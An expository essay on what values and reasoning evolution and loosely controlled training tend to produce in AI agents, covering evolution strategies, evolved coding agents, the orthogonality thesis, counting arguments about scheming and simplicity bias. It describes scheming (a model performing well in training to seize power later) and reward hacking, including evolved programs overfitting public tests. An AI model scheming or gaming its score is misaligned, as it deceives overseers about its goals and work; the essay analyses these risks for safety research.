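# What Artificial Minds Made by Evolution or Loosely Controlled Training Would Value, and How They Would Think

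## How selection and training shape an artificial agent

A selection process is any procedure that keeps, copies or strengthens some candidates and drops others, according to a score or to survival. Natural evolution is the oldest example. Training a modern AI system is another. Engineers choose a network, data and a score, and an automatic procedure then repeatedly adjusts the network to improve its score. In both cases, an agent's wants and reasoning matter only through what they lead it to do, so the process leaves them largely unspecified. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing harm, want to predict which wants and ways of reasoning such processes tend to produce.

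### Evolutionary search, step by step

Evolutionary search copies candidates with random or guided changes and keeps the better ones, generation after generation. For example, a program might evolve a hundred simulated wheeled robots to collect dirt from a floor. Each robot has twenty numbers that set how strongly each sensor drives each wheel. The numbers start out random, and most robots spin on the spot or run into a wall. The program runs every robot for a minute and scores it by how many pieces of dirt it picks up. One robot gets three pieces because its left dirt sensor happens to drive its right wheel, which turns it towards dirt. The program then keeps the ten best robots, makes ten copies of each, and adds a small random change (a mutation) to every number in every copy. It tests the new hundred in the same way and repeats the cycle until the scores stop rising.

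Fitness means how strongly the process copies or keeps a candidate relative to its rivals. A robot that collects three pieces of dirt therefore wins in the first generation but loses badly in the fiftieth, when the others collect thirty. Only the twenty numbers pass to the next generation. If a robot had a memory, anything it learned about the room during its minute would be lost.

Animals add a further step, because selection on their genes shapes their motives only through development and a lifetime of learning. Erden (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, stresses that a genome encodes cellular processes that build a body and respond to their surroundings as they do so, rather than a blueprint of the body.

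### Gradient training and reinforcement learning

Gradient training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, step by step in the direction that improves a computed score. A language model has billions of weights, and its first score is based on how well it predicts text. The network assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates, for every weight at once, which small change would have made the true next token more likely, and the weights move slightly in that direction. There is only one network, without rivals or copies, and each round of training starts with most of what earlier rounds put into it. Some learning can still be lost, since Erden points out that training on a new task tends to destroy what a network had learned on old ones.

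Erden interprets gradient training as a kind of selection. The random starting weights supply variation, and training strengthens the patterns that reduce error and weakens the rest. In this view, all the variation is there at the start, whereas evolution produces more in every generation.

Reinforcement learning reintroduces variation at the level of behaviour. The model attempts a task, the attempt is scored, and a gradient step makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025), the two main methods for language models are proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). PPO limits how far a single update can move the model and usually relies on a second network that estimates the value of a situation. GRPO omits that network and compares several answers to the same question.

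Suppose a model writes eight answers to an arithmetic problem and two are right. The GRPO update strengthens those two, and if the score depends only on the final result, it strengthens every step in them, including unsound steps that happened to lead to the right answer. If all eight are wrong, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them. This process selects among pieces of behaviour and leaves a single, slightly altered set of weights.

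Evolution strategies, an older family of methods now back in use, vary the weights instead and score whole models. In the version that Qiu and colleagues run on language models, the program makes N copies of the model, adds random noise ε to the weights of each, lets each copy answer the questions and records its reward. It then converts the rewards to standard scores Z (how far above or below the group's average each copy came) and moves the parent's weights θ by the weighted average of the noise:

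θ(new) = θ(old) + α · (1/N) · Σ Zₙεₙ

Each step moves the parent towards noise that helped and away from noise that hurt, and the learning rate α sets the size of the step. Only the average of the copies survives the round. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) contrasts this with reinforcement learning in biological terms, saying that a dopamine-like signal reinforces a single action, while evolution evaluates whole "patterns of life".

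Evolution and gradient training differ less than they seem to. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a broad class of scores, the evolutionary update converges to the ordinary gradient as the number of weights grows, provided the noise shrinks fast enough. Knowing whether a network was evolved or trained may therefore reveal little about the result. The score, the starting point and the situations in which the agent was scored probably matter more.

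### What the process rewards and what the agent wants

The selection target is what the process actually favours, such as offspring, reward or a test score. An agent's values are the outcomes or features it steers towards across situations. Its behaviour in a single situation may fit several different values. For example, a robot that collects dirt in its training room may be steering towards dirt or towards dark patches. To find out which, we would have to test it in a room where dirt and dark patches are in different places.

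Cognition is the processing between sensing and acting, such as memory, prediction and the comparison of options. A test score only loosely constrains cognition, because a long list of memorised responses can earn the same score as a system that plans. Agency, the capacity to choose actions for their expected results, comes in degrees. The twenty-number robot has next to none, because nothing in it represents what will happen if it turns left. A chess program that searches through future positions has a good deal of agency, but only within chess. A coding agent that plans a change, runs the tests and revises the plan has more, and can use it on a wider range of tasks.

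The designers' intentions are also separate from the selection target. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, borrows an example of a robot whose designer wants a clean office but whose fitness function rewards it for each mess it cleans. Evolution may then find a robot that makes messes in order to clean them. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, and it happens because the score is flawed. It does not show that the robot values its score. The robot could make the same messes and earn the same score if it valued clean floors that were recently dirty, or the motion of its brush, or if it had too little agency for talk of values to make sense.

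Lehman notes that even with the correct objective, search can stop at a local optimum (a solution that no small change improves) that does not reflect the designers' values. An agent may also come to value a proxy, something that only correlated with the target during training.

### How loosely people hold the process

In loosely controlled training, designers set or accept a score but do not specify, and cannot fully inspect, the motives and reasoning that produce it. Asking who sets the score, who controls copying, and who can inspect the agent's motives helps classify a case.

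| Case | Who sets the score? | Who controls copying? | Who can inspect the motives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural evolution | Nobody; survival and reproduction do the sorting | The organisms, by reproducing | Nobody, while it runs |
| Genetic algorithm (evolutionary search on a computer, as with the robots) | The programmer | The programmer | The programmer, if the result is small or readable |
| Reinforcement learning on a language model | The developer | The developer | The developer, in part |
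| Software that copies itself | Its author at first; later, whatever keeps copies in existence | The software | Whoever captures a copy, if its code is readable |

Of these methods, the genetic algorithm gives programmers the most control, though less than it seems. A programmer can read twenty numbers, but not an evolved network with millions of weights. Programmers also may not know what behavior the fitness function they write will reward. Lehman observes that no procedure exists for writing one complete enough to cover the moral intuitions, common sense and cultural norms that people take for granted. People can judge the candidates themselves in each round, as breeders do, but the work is monotonous and tiring, and the method is hard to scale.

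In reinforcement learning on a language model, the developer controls the score and the copying. The process is loose almost entirely because the developer has difficulty inspecting what the model has learned. Erden describes the learned structure of neural networks as mostly incomprehensible, with exceptions that concern very small problems or require tedious analysis for vague results. Erden is a critic of the whole approach and this judgment is somewhat harsh, but even if a milder one is right, the developer must still rely on behaviour for most conclusions about the model's motives.

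Software that copies itself does not necessarily evolve. A computer worm that reproduces exactly will spread or die out without adapting. Selection begins to shape such software when its copies differ, pass on their differences, and spread at different rates because of them. From then on, its programmer's purpose matters only to the extent that it helps copies persist. Control over copying also distinguishes breeding, where people decide which systems get copied, from open competition, where systems spread without human approval.

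### Methods in use in 2026

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) estimated that rerunning natural evolution by simulating a billion years of nervous systems within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ floating-point operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of that time could perform 10¹⁶. They thought more efficient search might reduce this requirement by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but found no firm basis for choosing among these figures.

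Frontier language models are made by pretraining on text followed by reinforcement learning. Researchers mostly use evolutionary search around or on top of such models, to improve prompts or to find good ways of merging several trained models into one. Using it on the weights themselves is newer. Qiu and colleagues used evolution strategies to fine-tune models of up to eight billion parameters, with only thirty perturbed copies per round, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. A three-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 10.0% correct to 60.5%, while the better of two settings of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, reached 32.5%. They also report that evolution strategies hacked the reward less than reinforcement learning did when training models to give concise answers. Their explanation is that evolution strategies improve the average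 score of many nearby models, which is harder to exploit than the score of one. If that explanation is right, the advantage should fade when the noise is so small that the update becomes a plain gradient step. These results come from one puzzle and one test of conciseness, so they only weakly support a general claim about reward hacking.

Sarkar and colleagues increased the population to more than a million by building each perturbation from two thin matrices rather than one full-sized one. They found the method competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks. They also used it to train a small language model from scratch, which predicted text slightly better than a network trained by backpropagation (3.40 bits per byte against 3.58, where lower is better). But the two networks had different architectures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. A follow-up paper, *EGGROLL,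 Unrolled* (September 2026), shows mathematically that for wide matrices, the version of the method that needs the least computation keeps nearly all the sampling efficiency of full-sized noise.

Programs are the most established material for artificial selection. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced an agent that evolves algorithms. In the loop described in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model takes the place of random mutation. It reads some of the better-scoring programs and writes new ones, which an automatic evaluator scores. The language model's weights do not change. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that one circuit design from this process went into the silicon of the company's next generation of AI chips. Since July 2026, any Google Cloud customer can run the system, but must supply a starting program and a script that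 scores the candidates (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, 2026).

An evolved program for routing warehouse staff has no real values, but its code is readable, so searches for such programs are a good place to observe selection. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines 121 runs of four similar search systems. The most common edit was retuning numerical settings, although structural changes were more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines the searches added were exact copies of lines they had earlier deleted. On programming-contest problems, the researchers rescored the winning programs with the contest's private tests, which the search had not used. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems they attempted, meaning that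 they had improved the public score at the expense of the private one. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its public score rose. These results measure the gap between a selection target and what people wanted from it, though the sample is small (30 pairings of run and problem).

The same approach can work on agents. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one coding agent, which is Python code wrapped around a language model whose weights stay frozen. In each round, a parent agent reads its test logs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy joins an archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores poorly. Agents with high scores and few offspring are most likely to become parents, but every agent in the archive has some chance. After 80 rounds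 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, the best agent solved 50% of the software repair tasks in SWE-bench, compared with 20% for the first agent.

Its successors change how selection works. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a Huxley-Gödel Machine that guides the search by a measure taken over an agent's clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. In the original, people set the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and the agents could not rewrite them. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends what agents can edit to include the code that generates the next agents.

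## The range of possible minds, and which of them are likely

Training and evolution leave an agent's motives largely undetermined, so many different minds could earn the same score. The philosopher Aaron Sloman named this variety in his 1984 essay "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". This space contains every mind design that could exist, whether or not any process would produce it. Yampolskiy (2014) writes in *The Universe of Minds* that Sloman saw many discontinuities in the space, rather than a smooth continuum or a single line dividing things with minds from things without. Sloman wanted researchers to survey what different minds can do and then explain those abilities by the designs behind them. He later argued in *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* that they should also study niches, the sets of requirements that different sorts of minds meet.

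In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) includes in that space Earth's animals, any extraterrestrial intelligence, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build. He thinks that traits that occur together in humans could occur separately in other minds. For example, an AI might be aware of its surroundings but feel no emotion and be unable to suffer.

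### Yudkowsky's argument from the number of designs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, argues in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008) that all humans fit inside a tiny dot on a map of possible minds. He reasons that humans cannot differ much in their basic mental machinery because they reproduce sexually. A complex organ needs many genes at once. If it needed ten, and only half the population carried each one, about one child in a thousand would have all ten, so evolution can build such organs only from genes that nearly everybody has. AI designs need not share basic machinery in this way, and Yudkowsky suggests that two of them might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia.

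The argument has four premises:

1. A string of bits can specify the design of a mind.
2. There are at least 2 to the power of a trillion strings of a trillion bits or fewer.
3. One counterexample refutes a claim about all minds, so such a claim has that many chances to be false.
4. One example proves that some mind has a given property, so a claim of this kind has equally many chances to be true.

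Yudkowsky concludes that people should resist making claims about what all minds do or what no mind does. He adds that people who think they know what any mind would do have mostly imagined themselves in its place.

The first premise holds if minds are a kind of software, which Yampolskiy argues any materialist should accept. Most strings encode no mind at all, and Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, rules out any general procedure for picking out the ones that do, but there are so many strings that this hardly matters.

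The talk of "chances" is more misleading, because the strings are not independent trials. If a property follows from the length of the description, or from what it is to be a mind, then every mind the strings describe will have it, however many strings there are. For example, no mind that fits into a trillion bits can start out knowing two trillion random bits. A huge number of designs can also contain very little variety. Yampolskiy proves that there are infinitely many minds by taking one with a favourite number N, copying it with N + 1 as the favourite, and so on without end. In a second proof, each mind pauses one nanosecond longer between steps than the one before. Both proofs work, but neither requires any two minds to have different motives.

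Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a reason to be wary of claims about all possible minds or none of them, but it does not show how common any trait is. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, a later version of the argument that assumes a billion yes-or-no design choices, explicitly allows claims about what most minds do. It also concludes that even if most minds have some unwelcome property, a designer may be able to find one that lacks it.

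### Possible, reachable and likely minds

To predict what evolution or training will produce, we need to know which minds are reachable and which are likely, as well as which are possible. A mind is reachable for a given process if the process could produce it from at least one of its starting points, and likely if the process would often produce it. People arguing about AI regularly confuse these three categories.

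The dirt-collecting robots show the difference between possible, reachable and likely minds. A robot that keeps a map of the room is possible, since engineers could build one, but the evolutionary search will never reach it because a robot's twenty numbers have nowhere to store a map. A robot that drives away from dirt is reachable, since some setting of the numbers produces it, but it is very unlikely to survive fifty generations of selection for collecting dirt. If the score rewarded avoiding dirt instead, that robot would become likely, but the set of reachable robots would stay the same.

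Researchers can deliberately train neural networks that fit their training data and fail on new data, but ordinary training rarely produces such networks. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues did this. Their "poisoned" networks labelled the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training of the same kind of network reached 98.5% accuracy on new data, even though poisoned solutions lay close by in the space of weights.

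Which minds are likely depends on the score, the data, the architecture and the starting point, and partly on luck, since two runs of the same process can end in different places. Natural selection and gradient training differ in most of these ways, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy bases his contrast between animal intelligence and that of language models on these differences.

### The orthogonality thesis

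The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at achieving goals, and a final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis and gave it its standard form in 2012. Yampolskiy's summary, that a system can have any combination of intelligence and goals, omits "almost" and "in principle".

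More formally, for almost every combination of intelligence level and final goal, there is a possible mind that has both. The thesis doesn't cover how likely each combination is. It would still be true if 999 in every 1,000 highly intelligent minds were kind, as long as unkind ones could exist.

A chess program searches through future positions and scores each one by how good it is for the program's side. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the program will search just as deeply for ways to lose. If planning in general can work like this, with the goal as a separate input, then a planner of any ability could serve a vast range of goals.

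The word "almost" allows for exceptions. A thermostat is too simple to have the goal of proving a theorem, and an agent that wants above all to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long.

A deeper objection, from moral philosophy, is that if there are moral facts, a very intelligent agent might discover them and come to care about them. But this would refute the thesis only if no possible mind could understand a moral fact and remain unmoved by it. That is hard to believe, since people often seem to do things they know are wrong. The weaker claim that intelligent minds tend to become more moral is easier to defend and would matter a great deal for prediction, but it is compatible with the thesis.

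Other critics doubt that goals and skills can be separated as the chess example suggests. Belrose and Pope quote the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that full separation is inefficient. A planner that can serve any goal has to keep information that is useless for its current one and forgo shortcuts that work only for that goal. Training on a single task should therefore produce networks in which the goal and the skill are mixed, with no sign to reverse. This seems right about much of what training produces, and it makes the thesis less important in practice, but it doesn't refute the thesis as a claim about which minds are possible. Yampolskiy also notes that some minds could have no final goals, or goals that change at random. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen's objection concerns self-preservation.

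The thesis is most useful as a reply to people who assume that a sufficiently intelligent AI would automatically be good. Arguing that a trained AI will probably be bad requires a further premise about what training tends to produce.

### Counting arguments

According to a counting argument for that premise, training will probably produce unwelcome values because most of the goals that fit the training are unwelcome. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) sets out a careful version about scheming, which means performing well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Suppose that developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to do well, such as gold coins, something that closely tracks them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want as many paperclips as possible over all of time, or staples, or happiness, because each of these goals gives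 it a reason to behave well now and gain power later. Since more goals lead to scheming than to honest good performance, the argument goes, we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things being equal.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not rely on it. He compares it with the claim that building a car must be very hard because most arrangements of car parts are not cars. Counting the arrangements ignores the power of the process that chooses among them. He imagines that there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every goal that is not schemer-like. If each step of gradient training can halve the set of remaining goals, a hundred steps would cancel that ratio, and a large training run may involve more than a million steps. Having more options in a category also does not necessarily make that category more likely to be chosen. A neighbourhood may have ten Chinese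 restaurants for every Mexican one, but if Bob prefers Mexican food, he will probably eat at a Mexican one.

He gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn a high reward, so without a good reason to think training would avoid them all, scheming deserves substantial probability. He admits that this argument is informal and unprincipled. Based on it and many other considerations, he estimates about a 25% chance of scheming in a model trained with standard methods that is goal-directed, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than humans.

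Belrose and Pope argue against both versions with a parody. They take a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs, and the number of ways to assign a sum to every pair is about 430 million digits long. Requiring the right answer on all 992 examples shortens that number by only about 4,300 digits. Almost none of the remaining assignments gets even half of the other sums right, so a counting argument would wrongly predict that the network fails on new problems. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting arguments are unsound in this field, and they put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

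They blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour one. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how we divide up the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. In this puzzle, we draw a triangle with three equal sides inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. We then draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, and work out how likely it is to be longer than a side of the triangle. Choosing the chord's two endpoints at random gives a probability of 1/3. Choosing a random point along a radius, and drawing the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, gives 1/2. Choosing the chord's midpoint at random from anywhere inside the circle gives 1/4. The problem is worse for goals, because nobody knows whether making paperclips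 and making staples should count as two goals or as a single goal of making office supplies.

A commenter on that post answers that friendly goals would take up a tiny share of the space under almost any way of dividing it. The post's author replies that only a vanishingly small share of the DNA sequences that would build an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would build one with legs, yet it isn't hard to set up a selection process that keeps producing legs. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, makes a similar comparison with creationists, who argue that working proteins are too rare among the possible ones for nature to have found them by chance.

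These comparisons show that an outcome can make up a small share of the possibilities without being improbable, but they fit the argument about scheming less well. An organism with a broken protein tends to leave fewer offspring, so natural selection can remove the protein. But if two goals lead to the same behaviour in every training episode, they earn the same score, so some other tendency of the training process has to determine which one the model learns.

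### Counting weights instead of functions

The most helpful replies to Belrose and Pope accept that networks generalise, but count something different. In the discussion of the essay, the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth both argued for a corrected version of the counting argument. Hubinger argued that the parody is wrong to count every function (every complete assignment of answers to inputs) equally. Training adjusts a network's weights, and far more settings of the weights produce a simple function than a complicated one.

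Suppose, for example, that 20 bits of memory specify an agent's goal, and that the agent ignores any bits left over once the description is complete. A goal with a 20-bit description can be stored in one way. A goal with a 10-bit description leaves 10 bits free, and since these can take any value, it can be stored in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. Counting memory states equally is therefore the same as weighting each goal by 2 to the power of minus its description length.

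Now suppose that 1,000 goals fit the training data and that 10 of them are acceptable.

| How the goals are weighted | Weight of the 10 acceptable goals | Weight of the 990 others | Chance of an acceptable goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| By simplicity, with acceptable goals at 10 bits and the rest at 20 | 10,240 | 990 | about 91% |
| By simplicity, with acceptable goals at 20 bits and the rest at 10 | 10 | 1,013,760 | about 0.001% |

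One could draw confidence, pessimism or near-certainty of disaster from the same list of goals, depending on how the goals are weighted. Each bit of difference in length doubles or halves the odds. The odds of an acceptable outcome start at 1 to 99, so acceptable goals have to be about seven bits shorter than the others before an acceptable outcome becomes more likely than not.

It is hard to say how much real goals differ in simplicity. Carlsmith points out that a capable model needs concepts such as honesty and reward whatever its goals are, so representing those concepts does not make one goal simpler than another. The relevant difference is in how many extra weights it takes to connect a concept to the model's motives. He imagines a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts. A 50-bit label can identify any of them, so at one weight per bit, the simplest goal could save at most about 50 weights, or one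 twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion weights. He concludes that any advantage schemers have in simplicity is probably very small.

How much a small difference in simplicity matters depends on why training favours simple goals. If they help only by freeing weights for other uses, which is the explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing, saving 50 weights out of a trillion makes no practical difference. If each extra bit halves the chance that training produces a goal, a 50-bit difference changes the odds by a factor of about a quadrillion. Carlsmith does not assume this second rule, but his estimate is reassuring only if the rule is false.

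### What is known about simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to settle on simple functions among those that fit their data. It could come from the training method, the network's structure, or both. The structural explanation is that simple functions leave more of the weights free to vary, as in the example of the spare bits. A network can answer "no" to every question with one strongly negative number in its last layer and almost anything elsewhere, whereas a network that recognises prime numbers needs many weights to work together. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) gives conditions for this kind of bias, including that the rule that turns weights into behaviour is short and nonlinear. *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (2018) proves that functions from random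 deep networks are insensitive to large changes in their inputs, which makes them simple by several measures. Some simple functions are still unlikely to arise.

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether this bias survives training. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient training, which estimates each step from a small random batch of data. For each of several small tasks with two possible answers, such as sorting film reviews, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starts. They stopped each one when it made no errors on the training data, and then recorded its answers on a test set. Separately, they estimated how often random weights that happened to fit the training data would give those same answers. For a function f that fits the training set S, this second probability is

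P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(f) is the chance that random weights produce f and P(S) is the chance that they fit the training data at all. P(S) is the same for every function that fits. The data therefore eliminate some functions and leave the relative odds of the rest as they were in the untrained network.

The probability of finding a given function by random sampling closely matched the probability of finding it by gradient training. Under random sampling, the probabilities of functions that fit the data varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. The few most probable functions were simple and made few errors, and gradient training usually found these same functions. Changing the optimizer or the batch size made smaller differences. The researchers conclude that the network's structure is the main source of the bias toward these functions. Their sampling estimates relied on an approximation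 that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and the tasks were tiny by current standards.

Evidence from random search also shows that good generalisation does not require a clever optimizer. Chiang and colleagues (2023), summarised in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), found that networks still generalise when the search uses no gradients, and even when it only samples random starting weights. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves a bound on the error of the "dumbest possible" learner, which picks uniformly at random from all the weight settings that fit the data, though nobody could run it in practice. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d can explain the data, but the learner uses a large one of width W and depth D. With n training examples, the learner's error rate on new cases is at most about wdWD/n, ignoring logarithmic terms and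 constants. The bound depends on the small network's size because the settings of the large network that reproduce the small one vastly outnumber those that fit the data but generalise badly.

Belrose and Pope are right that counting functions gives absurd predictions, but they go too far in rejecting counting altogether. Counting each weight setting equally correctly predicts that networks will generalise. The strict argument for scheming, however, relies on counting named goals, and nobody has shown that categories with more goals also have more weight settings that produce them. The results also suggest that evolving a network's weights would favour simple functions much as gradient training does, at least if the search ranges widely. A search that makes small changes to an already trained model will inherit more from that model.

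The bias towards simplicity is not universal and does not always help. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports that the bias depends on the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output, and that it causes shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a superficial cue. The theory also has a gap, because *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that classical learning theory proves a link between simple classes of models and good generalisation, while recent accounts rely on the simplicity of individual models without any such proof. Madhow and Wang's theorem covers one idealised learner and assumes that a small network can explain most of the data.

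More data can overcome a preference for shortcuts. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as minimising the combined length of two descriptions, one of the model and one of the data given the model. Suppose a network has to recognise cows. The rule "there is grass in the picture" takes 100 bits to describe and is wrong 5% of the time, while a rule about the shape of cows takes 1,000 bits and is never wrong. Correcting the grass rule's errors takes about 0.29 bits per picture, so the grass rule gives the shorter total up to roughly 3,100 pictures, and the shape rule gives the shorter total after that. On a partly artificial benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that real networks moved from simple to complex features in the order this theory predicts.

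An experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023) shows a similar change in an agent. In a video game where the coin was always at the right end of the level, the agent learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed this. Countless stranger goals would also have fitted the new episodes, but the agent learned none of them.

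The method worked because the agent began to lose reward by going right. It would not work on a schemer, which would collect the coin wherever it was until training ended. Some of those who replied to Belrose and Pope therefore argued that the good record of existing networks is weak evidence about more capable ones, since an agent that plays a simple video game cannot scheme. Belrose and Pope have a separate reason to expect little scheming. Networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes, while a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. This argument has some force, but language models already reverse an answer because of a single "not", so training can evidently produce sharp changes where they are useful.

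Predicting goals from simplicity alone also gives odd results. Carlsmith notes that if training strongly favoured the simplest possible long-term goal, and that goal were maximising hydrogen, then a model trained entirely on gold coins should end up with the hydrogen goal. He doubts this, and expects goals to relate in some way to what mattered during training. One possible reason is that a network can more easily turn a concept into a goal if it used that concept constantly in training. Gold coins, reward, and anything else that regularly accompanied them would then be more likely goals than hydrogen.

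## Why a selected agent need not value what it was selected for

If training tends to produce goals related to whatever regularly accompanied a high score, the selection target is only one of several goals the agent could end up with. Humans are the usual example. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, yet people want food, sex, company, status, music and many other things, and few couples who use contraception feel they are failing at what they really wanted. Many AI safety researchers expect trained agents' goals to differ from their selection targets in a similar way, while others think the comparison with evolution is badly misleading.

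### Proxies in living things

Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) builds on work by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors reproduce. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce, and people whose taste buds made them seek both had more surviving children. A scoop of ice cream now contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything those people ate, and the extra calories harm many who eat it, but taste buds still work the same way. A taste bud is a molecular sensor connected to the brain's reward circuitry. It makes its owner want more of what it detects, and nothing in it refers to children. Yudkowsky compares it to a Phillips screwdriver, which does not change shape to fit a flat-head screw just because its designer wanted it to turn screws.

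*Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) asks why evolution did not produce creatures that want only to spread their genes. Such a creature seems possible. It would need no separate appetite for food, because it would know that starving animals leave no offspring, and it would have no use for birth control. Part of the essay's answer is that biologists have understood inclusive genetic fitness for well under a century. This measure counts both an individual's own offspring and its help to relatives who carry the same genes. The rest of the answer is that brains that learn from reward existed for millions of years before brains that could plan far ahead. An animal with the earlier kind of brain cannot work out that fatty food in autumn will help it survive the winter and mate in spring, but it can learn to seek food that tastes good now. When planning did evolve, planning for the existing rewards was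 a much smaller change than replacing them all with a single new goal.

Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives the example of getting a slice of Swiss cheese from the fridge. Evolution gave people hunger, and they worked out for themselves that opening a fridge would help satisfy it. Intelligence therefore makes an animal better at satisfying its drives, without necessarily bringing those drives closer to what evolution selected for.

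### A taste that outlives its use

Suppose an animal eats a thousand meals in its life, each a choice between a nourishing food and a worthless one. Using its own judgement, it picks the nourishing food 70% of the time. A mutant is born with a taste for sweetness that overrides this judgement, and the sweeter food is the nourishing one 90% of the time. The mutant gets 900 good meals instead of 700. If the number of offspring is proportional to good meals, and offspring are copies of their parent, the taste will spread from one animal in a thousand to 99 in a hundred within about 46 generations.

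Then a plant with sweet, worthless fruit takes over the area, and the sweeter food is now the right choice only 10% of the time. An animal with a taste for sweetness gets 100 good meals, while one that relied on its judgement would still get 700. The animal with the taste keeps choosing the sweet fruit. It may notice that it is getting thin, but its preference was never based on a belief about nourishment, so evidence about nourishment does not remove it.

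Selection will now work against the taste. If one animal in a hundred still lacks it, animals without it will make up 99% of the population in about five generations. But this changes which animals exist, not the taste of an animal that is already eating the fruit. A trained network whose weights no longer change is in the same position.

The taste also stops helping if the animal's judgement is good enough. An animal that chose correctly 95% of the time would get 50 fewer good meals if it followed its taste instead, even before the environment changed. This suggests that proxies are most useful to agents that understand their surroundings poorly.

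### When selection favours a taste for intermediate things

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) derive a precise version of this condition in *Information, evolution and utility*. In their model, an agent can accept or reject an option, such as eating food that a rival is guarding. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce. The agent succeeds with probability p if it eats and q if it does not, but it sees only noisy signals of these probabilities. It turns both signals into estimates using the same rule, which may suit one signal better than the other.

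Let Δ be the true difference p − q, and let δ be the agent's estimate of that difference. The agent gets one unit of utility from success and an extra amount y from the act of eating. If y is zero, it cares only about success and treats eating purely as a means. If y is positive, it likes to eat for its own sake. It eats whenever

y + δ > 0

Selection favours whichever y leads to the most successes, and that value satisfies

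E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

The left side is the average true benefit of eating when the agent's estimate exactly cancels its taste, leaving it undecided. If eating is beneficial on average in those cases, a slightly stronger taste will increase the agent's chances, and if it is harmful, a slightly weaker taste will. A desire for success alone is best only if E[Δ | δ = 0] = 0, meaning that when the agent thinks the two choices are equally good, they are equally good on average.

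In one of the examples, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent sees it exactly. The chance of success from not eating, q, is always one in three, but the agent's signal about q is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent with no taste for food eats when p is larger than that random number, and succeeds 50% of the time. The best taste is worth a third of a success and raises the success rate to about 52.5%. An agent that knew q would reach 55.6%. The taste thus recovers nearly half of what the agent loses by not knowing q, without giving the agent any information about q.

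The strength of a taste therefore depends more on the agent's errors than on how valuable the action is. As Samuelson and Swinkels point out, an animal that likes sex and knows which behaviour leads to it needs no separate taste for courtship. When an agent's information about an action is nearly useless, its taste for that action should be overwhelming. For example, people can partly control their blinking, but they cannot comfortably stop for more than a few seconds, and they would rarely have good reason to. Only errors in close decisions matter, so an agent that overestimates the value of food on average may still do better with an added taste for it, if it underestimates that value when it is nearly undecided about whether to eat.

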